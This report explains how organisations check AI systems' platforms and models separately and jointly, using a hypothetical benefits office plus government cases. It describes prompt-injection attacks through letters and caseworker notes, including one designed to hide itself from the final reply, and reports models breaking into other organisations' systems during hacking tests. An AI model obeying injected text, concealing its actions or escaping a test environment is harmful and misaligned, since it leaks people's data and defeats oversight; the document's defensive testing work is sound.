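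Next, the testers list every way that a stranger's words can reach the assistant, and they try an attack through each one. Letters and email attachments are obvious routes, but past letters in the retrieval database and caseworkers' notes are easier to forget. The notes can carry a stranger's words because staff sometimes paste a claimant's message into them.

The red team should adapt its attacks to the defences, as in the model test. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reached the same conclusion from its experiments on agent hijacking, its term for prompt injection that makes an AI agent take harmful actions.

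*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports on a public competition in which participants made 1.8 million prompt injection attacks on agents powered by 22 models. More than 60,000 of the attacks, about one in 30, produced a policy violation. The agents worked in 44 realistic scenarios with tools and memory, so the result is more relevant to the assistant than a test of chat replies would be. But the models are from 2025, and an average over so many scenarios is a poor guide to any one of them.

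During the test, the office keeps its usual monitoring on and doesn't tell the monitoring staff which day the attacks will come. Otherwise, the test would measure how well the staff detect attacks they are expecting.

Testers have to score what the assistant did as well as what it wrote. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, a paper by Dziemian and colleagues, analyses a competition in which a successful attack had to cause a harmful action and leave no sign of it in the final reply. Participants attacked 13 leading models, according to NIST, which helped analyse the data. Users usually see only the final reply, so a tester who reads only replies could score a successful attack as harmless. EchoLeak's instruction not to mention the email was also meant to hide the attack.

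To assess the platform's response, the office can borrow four headings from a Defense Department manual on cyber testing. According to ExecutiveGov, the manual calls for evaluating whether a system can prevent, detect, analyse and recover from cyber events. For each harmful request, the testers record whether the platform stopped it, whether anyone noticed it, and whether staff could trace it to the text that caused it and undo the damage. Prevention matters most for email replies because they can't be unsent.

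Suppose the testers make 150 attacks through each input, all trying to get details from another claimant's file into a reply.

| Input | Attacks | Assistant made a harmful request | Platform stopped it | Request went through, but staff noticed within an hour | Request went through and nobody noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scanned letters | 150 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Email attachments | 150 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
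| Past letters | 150 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Caseworkers' notes | 150 | 6 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Total | 600 | 15 | 8 | 3 | 4 |

A test that used only scanned letters would have missed the main problem, which was the notes. It would have shown that the assistant followed 2% of the hidden lines and that the platform stopped every harmful request.

With only 15 harmful requests, the office has little evidence about how well the platform stops them. It can get more by temporarily replacing the model with a simple program that follows every hidden instruction. Suppose this program makes 600 harmful requests and the platform stops 570 of them, or 95%.

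In the joint test, seven of 600 attacks succeeded, more than the separate results would suggest if multiplied together. The assistant follows 2.5% of the attacks and the platform lets through 5% of harmful requests, which gives an expected success rate of about 0.125%, or fewer than one success in 600 attacks.

The multiplication is wrong because it treats the two defences as independent. Most of the 600 hidden lines were blunt, such as one asking for a hundred addresses. The platform easily stops that kind of request, but the assistant hardly ever follows such a line anyway. The lines it did follow were modest and plausible. Several said the writer had moved in with another claimant, which triggered the exception for couples, and the resulting request looked like ordinary casework to the platform. The EchoLeak email likewise had to look like routine business to get past the classifier, and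 an attacker who can see both defences will look for text that gets past both.

The office can now fix the exception by having its software open a second file only if a caseworker has already recorded the two people as a couple, whatever the letter says. Separately, the four requests went unnoticed because the alert rules ignored any lookup that followed a caseworker's note. Whoever wrote the rules assumed that only staff could add text there. After changing both the software and the alert rules, the testers should rerun all 600 attacks, write some new ones aimed at the changes, and send a few hundred ordinary letters from couples to check that the assistant can still answer them.

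## What happens when one check is used in place of the other

The joint test exposed the weakness in caseworkers' notes because the benefits office had already checked the platform and the model separately. An organisation that has done only one of those checks may mistakenly assume that it covers both the platform and the model.

Officials rarely publish what evidence they relied on for a decision, so it is usually hard to show that the decision resulted from using one check in place of the other. Most of the cases below show only that an organisation had evidence from one kind of check and little or none from the other.

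### Public comments and FedRAMP

When a US agency proposes a new rule, anyone can comment, and the agency has to consider the substantive arguments in the comments. Several agencies now use AI to sort or summarise them. They usually access the language models through cloud services with FedRAMP authorisation, which covers security but not fairness.

*When “Government-Approved” LLMs Silence Citizen Voices*, a study from the 2025 NeurIPS machine-learning conference, used matched texts to look for bias in these models. The design has a model summarise each of 10,000 real comments once with no information about the writer, then again with invented profiles that vary age, gender, education, political affiliation and location. The researchers measured how much the summary's meaning changed, which parts of the comment the model gave most weight, and how the framing changed.

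The researchers scored the results from 0 to 1, where 1 means the profile makes no difference. The models averaged below 0.5, which the researchers interpret as representing citizens at less than half of parity.

That figure is hard to use. The researchers describe their results as "initial testing", and the abstract gives no formula for the index, margin of error or separate figures for each model. One reported difference is that phrases such as "She urges" appeared only for women. A model that has been told the writer is a woman can call her "she" without losing any of her argument. In another example, one summary has "strategic flaw" where another has "incoherence", which could change how serious an objection sounds. An index that counts both kinds of difference could be low even if officials still saw every argument.

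Kim, Janssen and colleagues (2026) ran a more careful test in *All Public Voices Are Equal, But Are Some More Equal Than Others* and found much less bias. They registered their hypotheses and methods in advance. They took 182 comments sent to two federal agencies and added names that suggested the writer's race and gender, plus one of two occupations, street vendor or financial analyst. Eight models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, all available through FedRAMP-authorised services, produced more than 106,000 summaries.

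Only occupation had a consistent effect. Summaries of street vendors' comments were about 1% less similar in meaning to the originals, slightly more positive in tone, and written at a reading level 0.7 school grades lower. Gender had no effect, and the effects of race were inconsistent and seemed to come from particular names. Adding spelling and grammar mistakes made almost no difference. The 2025 study had blamed models for inferring education from writing style, but in the later study the models responded mainly to how well people argued and organised their comments.

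A 1% difference is small, and the main comparison had enough summaries (182 × 32 × 8 = 46,592) to detect differences that no official would notice. But the similarity score measures whether two texts cover the same content, not whether the summary gets the claims right, so the difference could come from omitting an adjective or the main objection. The models also received only a one-sentence instruction, and an agency's own system might do better or worse.

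The later study is the stronger evidence on race, gender and occupation. It didn't test age, political affiliation or location, so the 2025 findings on those remain unconfirmed. The size of the occupation effect varied by provider, so an agency's choice between two authorised models affects how fairly people are treated, and the agency probably doesn't know this.

Neither study examined how agencies made their decisions. According to the 2025 abstract, agencies assume that security compliance ensures fair representation, but the abstract gives no evidence of what officials assumed.

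### Grok in the US government

At least two agencies had examined Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, though critics often cite it as a model that the US government adopted without adequate testing.

In the first known review, in November 2024, the National Security Agency compared several language models. It concluded that Grok raised security concerns that others, including Anthropic's Claude, did not, according to people familiar with the review cited in *Government Agencies Raise Alarm About Use of Elon Musk’s Grok Chatbot* (Wall Street Journal, 2026). The Pentagon's AI office also declined to use Grok during the Biden administration, partly because of weak safeguards and too little red teaming by xAI.

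In July 2025 the same office gave xAI a contract worth up to $200 million, and similar contracts to Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. That month Grok posted antisemitic messages and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI apologised and blamed a code update, according to FedScoop's *Grok for Government appears stalled for now*. In August the General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much of the government's purchasing, launched USAi, a platform that lets federal staff try different models but did not include Grok.

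GSA then tested Grok 3 and Grok 4. Its safety team tried to reproduce the reported problems, looked for their cause and checked for systematic bias. The office of GSA's chief data officer reviewed the results and decided Grok 4 was usable within the safety team's guidelines, an official said in FedScoop's *xAI strikes GSA deal for Grok after weeks of speculation*. FedScoop had reported earlier that GSA was also studying how well models withstand attacks and how readily they spread hate speech.

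On 25 September 2025, GSA announced that any federal agency could buy Grok for 42 cents until March 2027. Axios' *Trump admin to use Elon Musk's Grok chatbot for government business* (2025) described this as approval for official use by every agency. But GSA offered FedRAMP-aligned subscriptions only as an "upgrade path", so the basic offer doesn't seem to have depended on a FedRAMP authorisation. The model test came before the platform check.

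The deal also included Grok 4 Fast, which doesn't appear in FedScoop's account of the testing. An agency that bought it would have needed to ask whether GSA's results applied to that version.

New concerns followed in early 2026. Branch (2026), in *The Trump Administration’s Grok Dilemma*, cites an estimate that Grok had generated 3 million sexualised images of people without their consent in a few days. Branch works for Public Citizen, a group that campaigns against federal use of Grok. The article also notes that the Energy Department was piloting Grok at Lawrence Livermore, a nuclear weapons laboratory, while the department's own inventory listed the pre-deployment testing as "in-progress".

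On 23 February, a defence official confirmed that xAI had signed an agreement for the military to use Grok in classified systems, according to Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (2026). Four days later, the Journal revealed that a GSA team had sent senior officials a report on Grok's safety problems. The report described "a broader tendency toward unsafe compliance in unguarded configurations". Officials had been told to put xAI's logo on the USAi website, but the model was still missing from the site, largely because of safety concerns.

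The Journal also reported that the team of Matthew Johnson, the Pentagon's chief of responsible AI, had sent memos about Grok's safety up the chain of command. Johnson had since left, partly because he was concerned that safety had become an afterthought.

GSA's purchasing chief, Josh Gruenbaum, told the Journal that the agency evaluates models rigorously and had followed its procedures. A Pentagon spokesman said the department looked forward to deploying Grok on GenAI.mil, its AI platform. Musk and xAI didn't respond to the Journal, and xAI didn't respond to Axios.

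GSA's two findings may be compatible. A model can meet an agency's guidelines with filters and careful instructions in place and still be unsafe without them. But an official who heard only that GSA had cleared Grok 4 wouldn't know which setup the finding covered.

The reported reasons for the classified deal have little to do with either kind of check, and none of the accounts cites a security approval. Claude was then the only model available in the military's classified systems, and the Pentagon was in a dispute with Anthropic, which refused to allow Claude's use for "all lawful purposes", a condition xAI accepted. Axios reported that the Pentagon might soon need a replacement for Claude. Johnson's memos had gone up the chain of command, so the Pentagon's mistake seems to have been going ahead despite warnings about the model, rather than misreading a security approval.

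It is unclear whether the Pentagon ran its own tests. Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) wrote to the defence secretary on 15 March to ask whether the department had put Grok through any test and evaluation process, as it typically does for other purchases. In May, more than two months after the classified deal, xAI agreed to let the Commerce Department test its models, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

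Government use of Grok may be small. Reuters found that Grok appeared in only three of more than 400 federal AI use cases documented for 2025, according to The American Bazaar. Choosing a rival model wouldn't remove the need for testing. In November 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, found that Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok had all produced information that could help someone carry out a terrorist attack, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026).

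### A new model under an old authorisation

A platform authorisation can stay in force while the model changes. When ChatGPT Enterprise received its FedRAMP authorisation, the most powerful model OpenAI offered agencies was GPT-5.5. OpenAI told them at the time that they would no longer have to choose between cutting-edge AI and "trusted deployment environments".

In August 2026, OpenAI made its GPT-5.6 models available to agencies through the same authorised product. *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use* (Kelley, 2026) notes that one of the new models had been involved in an autonomous digital attack weeks earlier. The word "trusted" described the environment, which had not changed when the new models were added.

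The government had tested the model separately, so this wasn't a clear case of substitution. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested GPT-5.6 before its wide release, and the administration had pushed OpenAI to limit early access to government-approved organisations. An agency that looked only at the FedRAMP label wouldn't have learned any of this. It would also need the test results to know how the model performed.

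### Chat tools for patient records

In the clearest example, the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) let staff use AI tools for a sensitive job without a safety review of that job. In January 2026, the department's inspector general warned in *Review of VHA's Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* that VA's health service had authorised two chat tools for use with patient information: VA GPT, which the department built, and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat. The officials responsible for AI had not coordinated with VA's National Center for Patient Safety before giving clinicians the tools, and the health service had no formal way to identify, track or resolve the risks.

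Permission to enter patient information answers a question about data. It doesn't answer whether a summary of a patient's record leaves out an allergy.

The inspector general's final report, *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026), came out in June. Inspectors looked at 135 prompts that staff had shared with each other and found that 79 were clinical. Of those, 56 were for writing clinical notes and 17 for summarising.

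VA was also piloting Ambient AI Scribe, a tool that listens to a visit and drafts the notes. VA classed the scribe as "high-impact", a federal category that requires testing before use, continued monitoring and human oversight. It didn't class the chat tools as high-impact, so none of those requirements applied to them, even though most of the clinical prompts were for much the same work as the scribe's.

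| | Ambient AI Scribe | General chat tools |
|---|---|---|
| Typical clinical use | Drafting notes | Drafting notes and summaries |
| High-impact category | Yes | No |
| Testing required before use | Yes | No |

VA's AI leaders told inspectors that using the chat tools was like using a search engine, and stressed that users were responsible for checking the results. The inspectors rejected the comparison because chat tools write new text rather than find existing pages. One AI leader also said the guidance was to minimise bureaucracy and "push risk management down to the lowest reasonable level". White House policy directed agencies to remove unnecessary requirements, but it also required safeguards in proportion to the risk.

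To show what could go wrong, the inspectors cite a study of another AI system for clinical documentation. That system had a hallucination rate of 1.5%, and 44% of the hallucinations were major, meaning they could have affected a patient's diagnosis or treatment if nobody corrected them. It also left out 3.5% of the relevant clinical sentences, and 17% of those omissions were major. Nobody had measured VA's tools, which could have done better or worse.

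VA's patient safety system receives about 180,000 reports a year, and the inspectors found none that mentioned AI. That didn't show that the chat tools were safe, because the system had no category for AI errors and VA couldn't tell which records a chat tool had helped to write. A doctor who found a wrong dose in a note might report a medication error without knowing that AI was involved.

VA accepted two of the inspectors' three recommendations and the third in principle. It plans to introduce performance assessments before use and a way to report AI errors, with a target date of April 2027.

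The inspectors recorded the search engine comparison and the wish to move fast as the reasons. They don't claim that VA mistook a security approval for a clinical one. Still, clinicians who heard that VA had authorised a tool for patient information could easily have assumed that somebody had tested it on patient notes. The inspectors themselves used Copilot Chat to review their evidence, but they used prompts they had evaluated and checked the output against the original documents.

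### DeepSeek's open database

People can also make the opposite substitution, treating a model's test results as evidence about the service that hosts it. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of open-weight models, is an example of how much a model and its hosting service can differ.

In January 2025, the security company Wiz found a DeepSeek database open to the public internet. The database had no password, and Wiz found it within minutes, according to Fortune (2025). Anyone else who found it could have taken full control of it. It held more than a million lines of logs, including chat histories and secret keys. DeepSeek secured it promptly after Wiz reported it.

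In September 2025, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation published an evaluation of DeepSeek's models. It compared their abilities with those of American models and tested, among other things, how readily they followed malicious instructions. Evaluators can run such tests on downloaded weights, using their own computers and without connecting to DeepSeek's servers, so even a perfect score would not have shown whether the database was secure. Closing the database also did not change how the models answered.

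Which finding matters more depends on how someone uses the model. A person who typed a medical question into DeepSeek's own app in January 2025 had reason to worry about the exposed database. A company that ran the weights on its own servers wasn't exposed to that leak, but it still had to worry about malicious instructions and about leaving its own database open.

A platform check can also miss leaks. Suppose an intruder copies customers' contact details from the software that a model developer uses to manage its accounts. If the authorisation boundary covers only the servers that run the model, an assessor has no reason to examine that software, and the leak would not affect any model test results. A customer concerned about its account details should ask which systems hold them and whether the certificate covers those systems.

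### Model tests that reached outside systems

In 2026, a model test could become a security incident. Taylor (2026), in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, describes disclosures that models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had each broken into other organisations' systems during testing. Mythos 5's attacks on real people during the UK institute's hacking evaluation were a similar failure.

In the most prominent incident, a system using OpenAI's models was taking a test of its hacking ability when it found a security loophole and used it to get into the production systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for developers. Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion without help from OpenAI, which took another five days to trace the attack to its own test.

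A test of hacking ability is meant to find out whether a model can break into systems. If the people running it build the test environment on the assumption that the model can't, they are relying on a result they don't have yet. A previous model's good behaviour is weak evidence for that assumption, because the new model may be more capable.

In October 2026, NIST, the NSA and CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, published joint guidance, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). It sets out ten voluntary practices, mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision. The agencies advise testers to:

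- give an agent access only to what the task needs
- restrict its network connections to a list of permitted destinations, and route them through a monitored gateway
- use infrastructure that they can throw away after one test
- build a way to stop the agent quickly, and test the controls before relying on them
- give outsiders a way to report that an agent has reached their systems

The agencies tell testers to expect that agents will often find and exploit configuration mistakes. An ordinary platform assessment might rate a forgotten firewall rule as minor because an outsider is unlikely to find it. But an agent inside the test environment may spend hours looking for such mistakes.

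The guidance also distinguishes cybersecurity incidents, which target a system or its information, from what the agencies call control incidents, in which an AI system takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that break the operator's limits. One event can be both, as when an agent under test breaks into another company's systems. But an agent that makes an unauthorised payment through an account it has permission to use might not trigger any security alarm.

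By this definition, a prompt injection isn't primarily a control incident, because an agent that follows it is acting on instructions. If the benefits office's assistant emailed out an address because of a hidden instruction, the office would have a data breach but might have nothing to enter in a log of control incidents. An office that counts only one kind of incident could therefore miss some of the ways its assistant fails.

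### Why people accept the wrong evidence

"Approved" had at least five meanings in the cases above, and people who hear the word rarely ask which one applies.

| Wording | What it referred to |
|---|---|
| "GSA Approved 6.26.25", in a contract file that FedScoop found | Apparently the contract terms |
| GSA's AI chief on how "we approve model families", also in FedScoop | Passing GSA's model evaluations |
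| Grok "approved" for every agency, in Axios | A purchasing offer |
| "Government-approved" models, in the title of the 2025 study | FedRAMP's security authorisation |
| Google and OpenAI's "approval" for unclassified use, in the Journal | Permission to operate at one level of secrecy |

The first three all involved GSA and Grok and fell within about three months. The contract file is dated less than two weeks before Grok's antisemitic posts, so anyone who took "GSA Approved" to mean GSA had tested the model's behaviour would have been badly misled.

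Separate teams make the confusion worse. At VA, the patient safety centre's AI lead told inspectors of only one meeting about AI with the health service's digital office, and said that attempts to make contact had never led to a joint group. The AI teams could see how popular the tools were, and the safety centre knew how to investigate errors, but neither had both kinds of knowledge. Each team can also reasonably assume that a tool already in wide use has passed the other team's review.

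Buyers also have a more practical reason to accept the wrong evidence. FedRAMP publishes a list of cloud services, but there is no equivalent list of models that have passed tests for accuracy or fairness, so a purchasing officer who has to attach a certificate will attach the FedRAMP one. Kim and colleagues suggest adding fairness benchmarks to federal purchasing. Taylor, who helped establish the government's AI safety work at NIST and now runs an AI company, wants agencies to require evidence of which constraints a supplier checked, how it checked them and how uncertain the results are.

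Such requirements would help, but people could misread a general benchmark as they misread certificates. A model that treats comments on environmental rules equally, whether they come from street vendors or financial analysts, might still miss urgent letters in Spanish.

Relying on a certificate isn't entirely irrational. A supplier that takes security seriously may also be careful about testing its models. Suppose half of the models on offer would be good enough for the benefits office, and that 80% of their suppliers have a security certificate, compared with 60% of the suppliers of the other half. The chance that a model with a certified supplier is good enough is then

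0.5 × 0.8 / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 57%

In this invented example, the certificate raises the chance that the model is good from 50% to 57%. Suppose the office also has a test on its own letters that 90% of good models and 10% of the others pass. Passing that test alone would raise the chance from 50% to 90%. A certificate can therefore be a fair reason to shortlist a supplier but a poor reason to skip the test.

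### Signs that a reviewer can look for

A reviewer can check each claim in the file by asking whether the evidence would change if the claim were false. The benefits office's cloud provider would have the same certificate if the office's recall were 60% instead of 90%, so the certificate is not evidence for the recall claim. The recall figure is likewise not evidence that the storage bucket is private, because it would be the same if the bucket were public.

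Other signs are quicker to spot.

| What the reviewer finds | What to ask for |
|---|---|
| A certificate as the only evidence of accuracy, safety or fairness | The number of test items, the failures and who scored them |
| A benchmark score or red-team report as evidence that data is secure | The access settings of the live system |
| A product name with no model version | The version tested and the version now running |
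| Accuracy or fairness marked "inherited" | The supplier's results on the same kind of text |
| Two tools doing the same job, with only one tested | The reason for treating them differently |
| No AI incidents, and no way to record one | A staff review of a random sample of outputs |
| A tool in use while its testing is "in progress" | The name of whoever accepted the risk in the meantime |
| A model test with no description of its environment | The network connections the model had, and who was watching them |

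None of these signs proves that someone used one check in place of the other. The missing evidence may be in another department, just as the government's tests of GPT-5.6 were done outside FedRAMP. The reviewer should ask for it before reporting a gap, and should read it to see how much was tested, since a team that says it tested the model may have used 3,000 letters or only 15.

### How common it is

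The cases show that an organisation can have one kind of evidence without the other, even when the stakes are high, but they don't show how often this happens. Inspectors, journalists and security researchers look where they expect to find problems, and an agency that ran both checks rarely makes the news. But many cases probably never come to light, because an organisation that has never tested its model may not know that anything is wrong.

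Most of these cases also don't prove that officials used one check in place of the other. The two studies of public comments measured models rather than decisions, the Pentagon went ahead with Grok despite warnings, and VA's leaders gave other reasons for leaving the chat tools untested. The evidence that a system can pass one check without passing the other is therefore much stronger than the evidence that officials confuse the two.

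A survey could measure the first of these by drawing 100 federal AI uses at random and checking whether each had a model test that matched its purpose. If 20 had a security authorisation but no such test, the estimated rate would be 20%, with a 95% interval from about 13% to 29%. To find out whether confusion was the cause, researchers would also have to interview the officials who signed off on those 20.

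The list the researchers sampled from would matter as much as the sample size. Agencies publish inventories of their AI uses, and the Energy Department's entry for Grok recorded that testing was unfinished. But a survey limited to uses that agencies class as high-impact would have left out VA's chat tools, which VA hadn't classed that way. The researchers would also have to ask staff what they actually use the tools for.

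## Combining the evidence, deciding and checking again

Once the benefits office has checked its platform, tested its model and attacked the two together, someone has to decide whether the assistant goes live. The evidence comes from people who may never have met. Penetration testers report vulnerabilities, statisticians report intervals, and lawyers report whether the office complies with the rules.

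*A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the US Defense Department's AI office, warns that separate reviews can each approve a system and miss a weakness that spans the areas they cover. In one example, penetration testers look for familiar software flaws and never try inputs designed to fool the model. In another, a safety board confirms that a robot's mechanical parts are reliable but doesn't consider that a misleading pattern in front of its camera could make it move dangerously.

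Kapusta and colleagues recommend building an assurance case, an argument, backed by evidence, that a stated claim about the system is true. The main claim is that the system will do its job within a defined scope without unacceptable risk, and smaller claims support it. Existing security and test reports can serve as evidence, so nobody has to repeat that work. Their framework doesn't include thresholds or roles, so each organisation has to set its own thresholds and decide who does what. They report no trial of the framework and say it needs more detail before people can use it in practice.

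### The decision file

The office can keep its assurance case in one table, with a row for each claim. In the four rows below, "build 14" means the exact combination of model, prompt, settings and software that the office tested.

| Claim | Evidence | Version and conditions | Uncertainty | Owner | Remaining risk | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only caseworkers can read the stored letters | A script read every access policy, and testers tried accounts that should fail | Settings on 1 December | Low for that day, but settings can change | Head of security | A caseworker misuses a valid account | Accept, and rerun the script nightly |
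| At most 100 summaries a month invent a concession | None found in 3,000 random letters | Build 14, post from March to May | Rate probably below 0.1% | Head of casework | Letters in Welsh, very long letters and the new housing benefit are untested | Accept, if staff read those letters themselves |
| Recall in Spanish is within 5 points of recall in English | 75% against 90%, on 200 urgent letters each | Build 14 | Gap of 8 to 22 points | Director of the benefits service | One urgent Spanish letter in four goes to the bottom of the pile | **Block release** |
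| No letter can make the assistant reveal another claimant's details | After repairs, no successes in 600 repeated attacks and 300 new ones | Build 14 with live permissions | Below 1% for attacks like the new ones | Assistant's service manager | A kind of attack that nobody tried | Accept, if a caseworker approves every email |

The 1% bound in the last row uses only the 300 new attacks. The office had already repaired the system against the other 600, so their failure is weaker evidence about attacks a stranger might try next.

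The Spanish row stops the release, however good the other rows are. If the office marked the rows 95, 95, 50 and 90, the average would be 82.5, which would look like a pass.

Instead of waiting for a better model, the office could limit the assistant to English letters and have staff read every Spanish one. The claim about equal recall would then no longer apply, but the office would need evidence that its software recognises Spanish letters and sends them all to staff.

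Even if the office can accept every row, one of the claims may still be false. If an official is 95% sure of each of 20 independent claims, the chance that all of them are true is only about 36% (0.95²⁰). The official should therefore consider what would happen if any given claim were false, and demand the strongest evidence for those where the resulting harm would be hardest to undo.

### The Defense Department's sequence

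DoD's 2025 guide to cybersecurity risk in AI sets out how evidence about the model and the platform reaches one official:

1. Security staff and developers establish early on what the system is for, what information it will hold and how much harm a breach could do.
2. One team takes the infrastructure through the ordinary authorisation process. Meanwhile, the developers build, scan, harden and test the model.
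3. The developers and the security team add the model's evidence, including its test results, to the infrastructure's authorisation package.
4. A security control assessor reviews the package.
5. The authorising official makes the final decision.
6. After approval, the security team monitors the system and reviews its controls at least once a year.

If the evidence is inadequate, the official can grant only a limited authorisation with conditions, and the team has to record the deficiencies in its plan of action.

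The fourth step is the weak point for behaviour, because a security assessor may not know how to interpret a recall figure. *Outpaced* (Carroll, 2026), a policy brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes assessors who demand documents about physical hardware for systems that run in the cloud. Carroll expects AI to widen this gap in expertise. The benefits office should therefore ask someone who understands the model tests to review the package alongside the security assessor.

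### Who answers for a behavioural failure

DoD's rule that authorising officials are not responsible for model performance is partly sensible. Carroll notes that one official with only a handful of staff may be in charge of hundreds of systems. That official is poorly placed to decide how many missed letters a benefits service can tolerate.

But DoD also wants performance figures to inform the official's decision, and it isn't clear what the official should do with a bad one. Suppose the package includes the 15-point gap between English and Spanish. The gap isn't a security risk, so the official might sign and assume that someone else will stop the launch. Carroll also argues that these officials are legally accountable mainly for preventing breaches, which don't include leaving a letter at the bottom of the pile.

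In DoD's guide, the system owner comes closest to being responsible for a model's behaviour. DoD expects its AI office and the owners of AI systems to set the performance thresholds a model must meet. It refers readers to its Responsible AI Toolkit for who does what when a model needs retraining.

The benefits office could settle the matter by requiring two signatures. The authorising official would accept the remaining security risk, and the director of the benefits service would accept the remaining risk from the model's behaviour. Either could block the release. The director is the right person to judge the Spanish gap because the service will have to deal with the tenants whose letters the model misses.

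Two signatures can also make things worse if each signer assumes the other has read the difficult parts. To prevent that, each signer should list the rows their signature covers, and every row should have one owner, even when both teams supplied the evidence.

### Reusing another organisation's evidence

Suppose a benefits office in another town wants the same assistant. Repeating every test would be wasteful, but some of the results won't apply there.

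DoD uses the term "reciprocity" for reusing another organisation's assessment. The new user has to review the test results and authorisation documents, as well as how the first organisation acquired the system and who developed it. Even a security approval may transfer only for some purposes. For example, DoD accepts a FedRAMP authorisation as enough for a cloud service that holds public information, but requires additional controls if the service will hold anything more sensitive.

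Model results depend on the post in a similar way. Suppose the first office's model has 92% recall on typed letters and 60% on handwritten ones, and that one urgent letter in 16 is handwritten. Its overall recall is

(15/16 × 92%) + (1/16 × 60%) = 90%

In the second town, half of the urgent letters are handwritten. If the model does as well on each type of letter there as it did in the first town, its overall recall will be 76%. The second office can predict this only if the first shares its results by type of letter. The second office should then check the prediction on a sample of its own post.

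In practice, organisations often fail to reuse even security evidence. Carroll gives three main reasons:

- Officials want different controls and paperwork, even for similar systems.
- It is hard to find an earlier assessment, get access to it and work out which parts apply.
- Officials have no strong incentive to accept someone else's work.

Many programmes therefore build a new package and upload the old documents again by hand, which Carroll calls "replication with extra steps".

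### Which changes reopen which checks

An approval applies to the system as it was on the day of the decision. Kapusta and colleagues recommend reassessing a system at regular intervals, after major changes and whenever someone identifies an unexpected risk. But people have to agree on what counts as major. Carroll found that the military's rules require teams to document "significant" changes without defining the word precisely. A manager with an urgent fix may have to either install it and hope it doesn't count as significant, or wait months for a review.

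The benefits office can avoid that choice by deciding in advance what each kind of change reopens.

| Change | Platform checks to reopen | Model checks to reopen |
|---|---|---|
| Security patch | Vulnerability scan, and any settings or network paths the patch affects | Paired test on the same 300 letters |
| New model version | Source, hash and signature of the file, and a scan of the file and its software | All of them, including recall by language, invented concessions and attacks |
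| New prompt | Who can edit the prompt, and whether the approved text reaches the model | Paired test in both languages, and the fixed list of attacks |
| New tool, such as a calendar | Permissions, network paths, logs and alerts | Joint test through every input, and the accuracy of answers that use the tool |
| New user group, such as another town's caseworkers and claimants | Accounts and access rules | Recall on the new claimants' letters, and whether the new staff notice errors |

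The office should also keep the previous version so that it can go back if a retest fails. DoD notes that packaging models in containers makes this easier. But undoing a security patch brings back the flaw it fixed, so it may be safer to keep the patch and have staff read more letters.

Evidence can also go out of date when the office has changed nothing. A new benefit can bring in letters unlike those in the test, and researchers can publish a new attack. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose that every audit finding should state the assumptions it depends on and lapse automatically when an important one stops being true. The office could do this with a program that marks rows as expired when the running system no longer matches build 14, or when a new type of letter makes up more than an agreed share of the post.

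### What the law requires

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act applies to providers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", which in practice means the most capable ones. Providers must assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. The article also lists model evaluation, including adversarial testing, and cybersecurity as separate duties. The cybersecurity duty covers both the model and its physical infrastructure. A security certificate for the data centre would therefore not satisfy the duty to evaluate the model.

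Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to be accurate, robust and secure to an appropriate level throughout their lives. The provider must state the system's accuracy in the instructions for use. The security requirements include dealing with poisoned training data and with inputs designed to make the model fail, so a provider can't meet them by checking servers alone.

The Act's high-risk list includes systems that public authorities use to assess whether people qualify for benefits. That may not cover sorting post by urgency, but it could cover summaries that caseworkers rely on to decide claims. An office in the EU would need legal advice, partly because an office that builds a system and puts it into service under its own name can be a provider as well as a deployer.

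The duties in Article 55 have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Act gave the European Commission power to enforce them from 2 August 2026. The Act as passed set the same 2026 date for its rules on most high-risk systems. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying those rules to December 2027 at the latest for listed uses such as benefits, and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a research agenda published in July, still gave 2026 as the year of full enforcement for high-risk systems. Anyone planning around these dates should check the current consolidated text of the Act.

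In the US, three state laws regulate large developers of the most capable models rather than organisations such as the benefits office. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires these developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess catastrophic risks and protect unreleased model weights. It also gives them 15 days to report critical safety incidents. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report such incidents, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of these developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

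If the benefits office were a US federal agency, it would need a security authorisation under federal information security law. The White House budget office's memorandum M-25-21 (2025) adds separate duties for high-impact AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. The agency has to test and monitor such a system and write an impact assessment, which includes an independent review and a signature from the person who accepts the risk. It also has to train the system's users and give affected people a way to appeal. These duties apply only if the agency classes the system as high-impact, which the Department of Veterans Affairs did not do with its chat tools.

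### Voluntary federal tests

A White House executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), also set up a voluntary US government scheme for testing models before release. *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) explains how the scheme works. Agencies develop classified tests of how well models can carry out cyberattacks, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". The developer of such a model can give the government access for up to 30 days before a wider release, which starts with selected "trusted partners". The order expressly rules out using it to create a mandatory licence.

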